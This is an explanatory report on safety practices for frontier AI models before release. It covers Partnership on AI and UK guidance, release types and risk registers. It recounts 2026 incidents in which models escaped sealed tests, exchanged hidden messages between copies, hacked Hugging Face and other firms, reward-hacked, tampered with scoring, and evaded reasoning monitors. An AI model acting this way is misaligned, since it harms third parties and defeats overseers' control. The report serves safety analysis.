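# Safety practices during the development of frontier AI models, before restricted release

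## The recommended practices and the models they cover

Safety practices during development are the steps a company takes to manage risk while it plans, trains and tests an AI model, before customers or the public can use it. They matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or beyond the current limit of capability. Developers, the organisations that train these models, can draw on several published lists of advice. One of the most detailed comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations. Its list has five practices for the development stage.

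### From plan to product

A developer first decides how large the model will be, how much computing power to use and what data to train on, and usually tests the training method on much smaller models to predict how the large one will turn out. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text, code and images. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the next predictions slightly better. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

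A freshly pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is poor at following instructions or completing tasks. Developers fix this with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A safety test at the end of pretraining can therefore miss abilities that only appear later. Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in time. Staff can test a checkpoint, return to it if later training goes wrong, or use it for work.

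Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that frontier companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. The paper gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, which the US company Anthropic made available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. Outside access comes last, often in steps, from a few testers to selected customers to everybody. In practice the stages overlap, and a company may use one checkpoint internally while training the next.

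### The Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI (2023) released the first version of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety. Madhulika Srikumar, the organisation's lead for AI safety, ran the drafting, and people from more than 40 institutions took part. The guidance credits a working group of fifteen, eight of whom worked for technology companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and IBM. Having developers help write the advice they are supposed to follow probably made it more practical, but it did not commit anyone to following it. According to a note under the list of names, the text should not be read as the view of any contributor or organisation.

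The public could comment until January 2024. Many of the comments concerned models whose weights anyone can download, and in July 2024 the Partnership on AI published a separate document on how the companies that adapt, host and build on those models should share responsibility for them. In November 2024 it published an expanded version of its guidance as three checklists. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* presents these as the three scenarios that most need their own approach, and one of them covers frontier models under restricted release. The expansion was mostly about actors other than the developer. The short descriptions of the five development practices have not changed since October 2023, so the core advice on how to develop a frontier model safely is now more than three years old.

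The guidance works as a grid. A developer (the Partnership on AI says "model provider") first picks one of three model types:

- specialised narrow-purpose models, such as music generators;
- "advanced" models, a broad group that takes in chatbots, code generators and voice imitation;
- "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models.

The developer then picks one of four release types, and the combination of model type and release type determines which of 22 guidelines apply. The list gets longer as models become more capable and more people can access them. In the 2023 edition, Partnership on AI applied all 22 only to frontier models under restricted release.

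### Does "frontier" still pick anything out?

The Partnership on AI defines frontier models as cutting-edge general-purpose models whose abilities across text, images and other kinds of data go well beyond those of the best existing models. Its November 2024 checklist, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, breaks this definition into four criteria. A model qualifies under the checklist if it meets "at least some" of them, whereas the website requires only one.

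Take Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, and go through them.

Claude Fable 5.2 is probably a significant advance on the state of the art, though this depends on the task. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests the model scored 49.1% on a coding benchmark, against 45.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A lead of under four points over Opus 5.5 is hard to call paradigm-shifting. But Fable 5.2 more than doubled GPT-6 Astra's score on a simulated robotics benchmark, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

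An outsider can't tell whether Fable 5.2 represents a breakthrough in parameter count or computing power. Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish either number, and the fact that Fable 5.2 is priced lower than its predecessors isn't evidence either way.

*Self-learning beyond that of current AI systems.* The guidance contains no definition of self-learning, so it is unclear what would count.

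*Direct action in the real world through a released interface.* The model meets this criterion, since Anthropic's engineers used it to carry out large software migrations. But the criterion is too broad, because almost any commercial coding assistant can now run commands on a computer, including many cheap ones that nobody would call frontier.

Fable 5.2 therefore qualifies on either reading, but the website's "any one will do" would also cover much of the market. The drafters clearly intended a narrower category, for models that did not yet exist in 2023. Their website lists GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the "advanced" type, and its only example of a frontier model is "extremely large multimodal models", with no product named.

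Since then the limit has moved quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, described Fable 5 as state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks. By September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) was presenting the successors as the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work. Fable 5.2 followed in November, making three generations from one company in five months. If "frontier" means ahead of all other models, Fable 5 stopped being a frontier model within about three months, though it was no less dangerous than before.

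The word "frontier" is therefore not much use for judging a model that already exists. Company safety policies avoid this problem by using capability thresholds, which are fixed levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards and don't change when a rival releases a better model. One example is the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used such thresholds.

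But these practices begin before training, when there is no model to measure and the developer has only a plan and a forecast. A company about to spend heavily on matching or beating the world's best model knows that it is doing so, so a relative definition can still separate a handful of developers from everyone else. The definition should include developers who aim to match the most capable model as well as those who aim to surpass it, because a model that only matches it can do about as much harm. The UK's October 2023 definition includes both, covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used much the same test in its first year to choose which systems to evaluate.

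Under the guidance, a developer unsure which type its model belongs to should choose the more capable type. Developers should also go through the guidelines again if an update drastically extends what a model can do compared with its initial release. Using the initial release as the baseline, rather than the previous version, makes it harder to avoid this step by splitting a large increase in capability into small updates.

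### Four kinds of release

Under restricted release, outsiders use the model through an interface that the developer controls, such as an app, a cloud platform or a programming interface (API), and never receive the weights. The developer can monitor use, block a customer or withdraw the model. With an open release, it gives up most of that control because it cannot recall systems that others have built on downloaded weights.

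| Release type | What outsiders get | Guidelines for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The weights, sometimes also code and data | No list; advice to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access |
| Restricted | Use through a controlled interface | All 22 |
| Research | Demonstrations or components for others to study and build on | 13 |
| Closed | Nothing, apart from limited outside testing | 8 |

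The Partnership on AI uses the term "closed" inconsistently. On the website, it means a model that a company develops confidentially, with access only for staff and a few outside testers. By November 2024, the Partnership on AI was also using it for models that a company builds directly into its own products without releasing them, as social media companies do with recommender systems. The closed-development checklist, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, gives the definition of restricted release in place of its own, apparently by mistake. It also leaves out the pre-systems card. It is unclear whether this was intended, since the website includes the text about the card in the closed category, under the heading for upstream security.

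Developers choose a category based on the intended first release, so a model intended for customers should get the full 22 guidelines from the start. A model that a company plans to keep for its own use gets eight, and none of them covers monitoring the model once people are using it.

"Restricted" is now also used to describe models open only to selected users. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In the headline of *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), TechSpot described the company as "keeping Mythos restricted". Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, called Mythos "unreleased", although about 150 organisations had been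 receiving a preview since April. In the Partnership on AI's terms, both forms are restricted releases because nobody outside the company gets the weights. Mythos is also a limited-access release, which is a restricted release open only to selected, vetted users.

Anyone can sign up for Fable, so its safeguards have to work against any user, while protecting Mythos depends heavily on vetting its users.

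### The five practices

For the research and development stage, the Partnership on AI recommends that the developer of a frontier model do the following:

1. **Scan for novel risks:** look for ways the model could cause harm that existing tests and thresholds do not cover.
2. **Iterate responsibly:** forecast what the model will be able to do, start small, test at each step and widen access gradually.
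3. **Assess upstream security:** find and fix weaknesses through which someone could steal the model or tamper with it while it is being made.
4. **Write a pre-systems card:** set down the planned data, tests and safeguards before development begins.
5. **Set up risk management structures:** create bodies and procedures that lay down rules for development and release, including when *not* to release.

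Responsible iteration and the pre-systems card are additions for frontier models. An "advanced" model in closed development, for instance, gets only the other three.

Each practice has a baseline part and a recommended part. Both parts are recommendations, but "baseline" marks the suggested minimum for meeting the guidance and "recommended" marks what goes beyond it. In upstream security, for example, testing whether an intruder could get into the company's systems is baseline, while paying outsiders to report flaws is recommended.

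The baseline for the five practices has fifteen items. It leaves out keeping a record of each iteration, showing the pre-systems card to independent experts, and telling the public how the company governs its own risks, all of which are only recommended. A developer could therefore meet the baseline and leave outsiders with little means of checking that it had. The drafters were tentative about parts of the list. They describe responsible iteration as "an emerging and less-explored guardrail" and note that baseline practices for disclosure are still taking shape.

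### What comes later

The other 17 guidelines are not specific to the development stage. Six apply to pre-deployment, when a model is finished or nearly finished but not yet released: internal evaluation, external evaluation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), public reporting, documentation for businesses that will build on the model, and safeguards against misuse. Four apply after release and cover monitoring, incident reporting, reporting on how people use the models, and retiring old ones. The remaining seven apply throughout a model's life and cover matters such as data workers' pay and environmental impact.

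The stages overlap. Red teaming is officially a pre-deployment guideline, but its baseline includes repeated red teaming throughout development, and it is also part of two of the five development practices. Conversely, responsible iteration extends beyond development to trial releases outside the company. The scheme also has no separate stage for internal deployment. During the weeks when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview and the public did not, the model counted as "pre-deployment" under this scheme, although it was already deployed in the ordinary sense of the word.

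### The British list

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) three days after the Partnership on AI first released its guidance. The document sets out nine processes and describes itself as a potential menu for a very small number of organisations, with nothing on it mandatory. Much of it overlaps with the Partnership on AI's guidance, including evaluation and red teaming, security for model weights, and reporting. It arranges the processes by theme instead of by stage, which makes it harder to tell what a developer should have finished before training starts.

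The first process in "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety", called "responsible capability scaling", is considerably firmer than the Partnership on AI's five practices. It calls for a developer to assess risk before development, decide in advance what level of risk it will not accept, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The Partnership's practices include rules about when to withhold a model from release, but no thresholds and no pause in training. "Emerging Processes" recommends assessing risk before development because a high-risk model can do harm without being released, if it leaks or someone steals it. Companies have taken up this process, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve with published frontier safety policies.

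Neither list includes much on models used inside the company that built them, and British institutions have since returned to the subject. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A month later, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in Britain's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

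## Why safety work starts before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a company can put the public at risk merely by possessing a frontier model or using it internally. For most products, a safety test just before sale is enough. A car that would fail its crash test hurts nobody while it sits in the factory, because the danger falls mainly on the people who buy and drive it. METR compares frontier models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before deployment.

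The case for starting safety work during development has four premises:

1. A model can cause harm before any outsider may use it, through theft, misuse by insiders or its own actions.
2. By the time of release, a developer can no longer repair some of the faults that arose in development.
3. Tests just before launch come late and under commercial pressure.
4. Earlier work lowers these risks at a tolerable cost.

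METR argues for adding earlier safety work to pre-release tests, which it still considers necessary. The argument was mostly a prediction when METR published it in January 2025. Actual cases came in the summer of 2026, all of them concerning the models' own actions.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models through ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking exercises, to measure their maximum cyberattack ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had recently released, and a stronger research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems, because the filters would have hidden part of the models' ability. Copies of the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where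 people share AI models and datasets. The copies were looking for the answers to the exercises.

The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they gained enough control to change the company's private source code, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. The models also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into one of OpenAI's own research clusters, where they gained full administrator access.

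Hugging Face noticed the attack first, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the attack a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of models in training began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, although the company intended them to work alone, and an internal team saw some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the models' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and resumed testing without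 understanding what had happened. By 8 July the copies had found a new way to exchange messages, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models and its own precautions. The models had learned to cheat, and they kept going on exercises that looked impossible. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the exercises the copies discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI had also not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. In later experiments, running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. By August, OpenAI was using a monitor of models' written reasoning that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

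### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which staff found three incidents within two days. They found a fourth in August, in records the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

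In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, built by an outside firm, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As at OpenAI, the safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

| Model under test | Harm outside the test | How the model behaved |
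|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from a real company, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
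| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Went ahead after failing to abort its task |

At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, so Anthropic itself took about seven months to find it.

First accounts written within a week of an incident's discovery deserve some caution. On 30 July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a faulty test set-up, saying the models believed they were in a simulation because their instructions said so. In September, it published a longer assessment that blamed the models themselves for reading evidence in a biased way and pursuing a task recklessly. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence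 was unambiguous. Anthropic also regretted having made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. In July it had cited the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but when researchers reran that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

Meta then found that its models had also hacked into companies from supposedly sealed environments, according to the Center for AI Safety. On 18 September, Google announced that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*).

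### Do these cases count as harm before release?

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is relevant to safety before release, even though the model was already public, because OpenAI's testers were running it without the safeguards used in the customer version. The danger came from what the company was doing internally, and the release date made little difference. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a broader warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not applied safeguards to their internal models.

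The tests themselves caused the harm. Developers test for dangerous abilities because they don't know what a model can do, and the same uncertainty makes the tests risky. Testing earlier would add to this risk if the test environment were badly sealed.

A common objection to the first premise is that most checkpoints are harmless, and the evidence supports this. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* described the damage from the incidents at the two companies as apparently limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

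So it would be wasteful to test every checkpoint to the same depth. But the premise holds even if only some models can do harm, and a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see rare events. METR also studied agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR suggests that companies should at least test for dangerous abilities before most of their staff start using a model, which seems about right.

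For theft and misuse by insiders, the premise is supported by reasoning, not by the evidence above. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, and an employee with access to a powerful model could use it for private or ideological ends without the public ever knowing.

### How far ahead the internal models are

The further a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones, the more there is to worry about before release. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* estimates this gap at Anthropic for each day from late February to late September 2026, using a chart from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The gap is measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On average, Anthropic's best internal model was about 5 points ahead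 of its best public one, or 5.4 after adjusting for the rollback of Fable.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's earlier rate of improvement as about 15.5 points a year, which makes the 5-point gap nearly four months of progress. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. At double speed, 5 points is about two months, roughly in line with the six weeks or more that staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement. The real lead is probably somewhat longer, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and smaller teams presumably had it sooner. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found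 most informative.

Jacob Brinton proposes closing the gap with a rule that companies could use only publicly released models for their own AI research. He argues that the lag keeps the public uninformed and intensifies the race between companies, though he concedes that the rule would not slow development enough on its own. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a more specific version, in which no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. A company could comply by releasing a safeguarded version such as Fable while its researchers used Mythos. Patel mainly argues that monitoring too weak to catch a member of the public building a bioweapon is also too weak to supervise a model building its successor.

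That argument works for a model's own misbehaviour, but much less well for misuse. A model that would help anyone make a weapon may be far too dangerous for the public but still acceptable in the hands of a few supervised researchers. *AI safety is not a model property* argues more generally that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model. Brinton's rule could also tempt companies to release models too soon so that their own researchers could start using them. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because the attack came out of a test, and developers have to test a model before releasing it. The better reason for the rule is that companies would have to make their strongest models safe enough for outsiders, who could then see what the models can do.

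*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so it is hard to know how widely staff share these fears.

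In its reply, Anthropic largely accepts the first premise. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. If companies keep their best models internal, checks done only at release will never be applied to them. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released. EU law may still cover such models, however, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

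### Faults that a late fix does not remove

Developers can still change a model's behaviour late on, so the second premise holds up better in a narrower form that allows for this. ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made a large difference in OpenAI's experiments, and Anthropic found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning.

Theft is the simplest reason to start safety work before release. A company can end the harm from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or stopping its own staff from using it. But someone can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them, so METR considers training much harder to reverse than release. Poisoned data is also hard to undo, because it can leave hidden behaviour in a model that looks finished and sound.

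Flawed training tasks are a less obvious case. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. The training had made it willing to do harm for a high score in ways it had not practised.

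A problem that arises in training is easier to undo if the developer notices it early. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview and went back to an earlier checkpoint, losing three days of training. A year earlier, it had noticed the same problem in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, when going back would have meant discarding much more work. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training afterwards for the source of the model's biased reasoning but found no single root cause, so it had no obvious point to go back to.

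Some faults also damage the tools developers use to find them. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on this reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When the company tested a new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because it relied on the model's own reasoning that the setting was a simulation. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which blocks actions as they happen, did catch this kind of behaviour. Still, if a developer leaves safeguards until the end, the model may already have learned to defeat some of them.

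### Testing just before launch

If staff have been using a model for weeks, a test before launch comes too late to prevent harm from that use. Final tests can also miss serious problems. In 2026, Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release had not warned it how severe a model's misalignment could be. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the exercise's limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again.

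The same tests probably would not have done better a few months earlier. They failed because nobody had thought of the right situation to test, and that can happen at any stage. But starting early gives a developer time to write a better test after the first surprise, without a launch date approaching.

The claim about commercial pressure has less evidence behind it. Employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, but that is weaker evidence than a documented case of a company overriding a failed test. OpenAI did delay the release of its Astra model in August because of its hacking abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety. Staff can also make poor decisions when no launch is at stake. No release depended on the research model that OpenAI was testing in June, yet on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert.

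Early tests study a model that will gain abilities in later training, so a clean result proves little. This partly weakens the claim that earlier work lowers the risk, but a bad result is much more useful. The messages that an OpenAI team noticed in May were an early form of the cooperation between copies that made the July attack possible. Developers should therefore use early tests to catch warning signs, and repeat the tests as the model develops.

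### What earlier work costs

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It also reports moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and pausing most new product features. The company still released Fable 5 in June and updated it twice by November, so the disruption was evidently manageable.

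OpenAI accepted more disruption to its work, and only after the accident. It paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Extending its monitoring to the hacking tests beforehand would surely have been far less disruptive. Testers have reason to switch off filters that block attacks, since a filtered model can't show its full ability. But a monitor that watches for attempts to leave the test environment, and alerts someone who can stop the run, need not interfere with the test.

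The benefits are harder to measure. Anthropic suspects that its work in the spring prevented worse incidents, but it can't show this. It also concedes that the effort overlooked tests run by outside firms, where its own incidents happened. Its newer models do behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That rate is still high. The newer models also acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do in a real one.

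Delay can also help rivals, which is the most serious objection to the claim that the burden of safety work is tolerable. In July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on slowing automated AI development. According to the Center for AI Safety, they acknowledged that competition makes it difficult for any company or country to hold back alone, and they asked the US government to support the tools that a shared slowdown would need. AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights trail the leading closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. A company that stopped for half a year on its own could lose most of that lead, and the developers that overtook it might take less care. The objection is much weaker against monitoring, sealed test environments and checks on training tasks, most of which took Anthropic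 days or weeks.

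## Scanning for new kinds of risk

The first of the Partnership on AI's five practices addresses dangers that a developer has not yet thought of, whereas monitors and sealed test environments protect against those it already expects. Whether a risk counts as novel depends on the tests a developer already has, so the same risk can be novel at one company and routine at another.

### What the practice involves

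The Partnership on AI puts four things in the baseline. A developer should:

- run evaluations and experiments to find new indicators of risk, including harms to society, malicious uses, dangerous capabilities such as persuasion, and risks that are still speculative;
- study what could go wrong when people build the model into unexpected products or use it in unexpected ways;
- estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it could do;
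- probe for new risks regularly, for instance by bringing in red teamers from outside the company.

The recommended part adds work with governments, other developers and academics on finding novel risks and disclosing them responsibly.

An indicator is something a tester can observe that shows that a risk is growing. For example, a tester can measure how far a conversation with a model shifts people's opinions, although nobody can directly measure whether the model will distort an election.

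Scanning is different from testing against a capability threshold, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example of threshold testing. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 met its lower threshold, because the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not meet the higher threshold, because it could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. These results are useful, but no biology test, however good, will reveal that the same model has learned to break ciphers.

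The Partnership on AI's checklist does not fully separate testing for known risks from scanning for new ones. Its guidelines on testing before release mostly cover "identified risks", but the baseline for internal evaluation also includes novel ones. In practice, a threshold test produces a judgment about a model, while a successful scan produces a new test for a risk that is then no longer novel.

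### From a worry to a test

The guidance has no step-by-step procedure, but readers can piece most of one together from two longer documents. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026 version) is the company's safety policy. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a set of risk-management standards from the University of California, Berkeley.

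Scanning starts with a list of candidate risks. Meta holds workshops with its own staff and outside experts, and draws on published research, user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. For certain risks it has to include government officials, because only they have the necessary knowledge. Meta then keeps only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. This filter suits a policy on catastrophes, and Meta deals with other harms elsewhere. A developer that used only this filter would miss many of the harms to society on the Partnership on AI's list, which tend to build up slowly.

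Each candidate risk then needs an indicator. Meta's framework shows how this might work for the risk of an AI system directing swarms of drones to injure people, which Meta considers too immature for a formal threshold. Testers could first check whether the model can fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture inside a house. If it can't do this in a simple simulation, Meta may conclude that it can't do it in the real world either. If it can, testers move on to a controlled real environment. A simple first test like this should err toward raising too many alarms.

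Next, testers try the indicator on checkpoints with the safeguards removed, because a thief or a clever user may get past a refusal. Meta typically tests a version from before it added safeguards, and sometimes trains a copy never to refuse. It gives the copy suitable tools and lets it work until more effort stops improving the results. Staff then read the records for failures that an attacker could easily fix. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of this kind, so developers have to seal and monitor the test environment more tightly than usual. Meta also keeps some tests away from the teams that train the model, so that they can't tune it to pass.

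Rating likelihood and severity is the weakest step. Barrett and colleagues recommend basing the ratings on expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team, but a novel risk has little or no history of this kind. They also recommend continuing to track an important risk even when nobody can measure it yet, which is sensible because the least understood risks would otherwise drop off the list.

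Finally, each risk needs a named person who must act when its indicator changes. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the testing continued.

### One entry in a risk register

A risk register is a running list of risks with a rating, an owner and a next action for each. A developer would have had reason to add an entry on code-breaking in August 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

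All the numbers in this entry are invented.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model finds a weakness in cryptography that people rely on today | Anthropic's July results |
| Indicator | Breaks 6 of 40 deliberately weakened ciphers; the previous model broke 2 | Measurement |
| Chance of a serious finding within six months | 5% (range 1–20%) | Guess |
| Chance that an attacker gets it before defenders switch | 10% (range 2–30%) | Guess |
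| Harm in that case | $50 billion (range $5–500 billion) | Guess |
| Owner | Head of cybersecurity testing | Decision |
| Next action | Repeat the test at each checkpoint; limit who sees results; agree on a government contact | Decision |

Multiplying the three central guesses gives an expected harm of 0.05 × 0.10 × $50 billion, or $250 million. Using the low end of all three ranges gives $1 million, and using the high end gives $30 billion. That spread exaggerates the uncertainty, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the $250 million figure is still clearly too uncertain to quote.

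Even the measured success rate of 15% (6 of 40) is uncertain, because with so few ciphers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. The 5% figure also includes an unstated guess about how results on weakened ciphers carry over to real ones.

The arithmetic can still help with decisions. If showing the results to only a dozen people would halve the chance of a leak and cost $200,000, it would save $125 million on the central guesses and $500,000 on the most optimistic ones, so the precaution is worth taking either way. Writing the guess down also lets colleagues check it later. By December, this developer would have had good reason to think 5% was too low.

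### Comparable models and the Berkeley steps

Meta tries to make its guesses about a new model's risks less arbitrary by using a "reference class", a group of existing models that it expects the new one to resemble. Before development, staff write down the abilities they expect, the computing power they plan to use, the kinds of data the model will handle, its intended uses and how they plan to release it. They then find the closest matches among Meta's and other companies' models and test them. The results help staff predict risks, choose tests for the new model and identify safeguards that might work. During training, staff compare the new model with the group, and an unexpectedly good result can trigger more tests.

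For example, if a half-trained checkpoint succeeds at planning a network break-in and every comparable model fails, the testers learn early that their expectations were wrong. They don't need to have predicted the ability, but one of their tests must measure it.

The method works best for a model that is catching up with others. A model that goes beyond all existing ones has no close match in the respects that matter most. Developers also can't test their rivals' unreleased models, and the leading companies all have some. The framework acknowledges in a footnote that there may always be "unknown unknowns".

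The Berkeley profile is broader and less tied to one company. It adapts a general framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which sorts risk work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. Barrett and colleagues set nine high-priority steps as the minimum. A developer identifies foreseeable uses and abuses, assesses whether any could have severe or catastrophic effects, sets limits on the risk it will tolerate, and uses red teams to look for dangerous abilities. It tracks the risks it finds, including those it can't measure, puts controls in place, and reports to the people affected. It also takes on the risks it is best placed to handle, and reviews all of this before each major investment in development or release.

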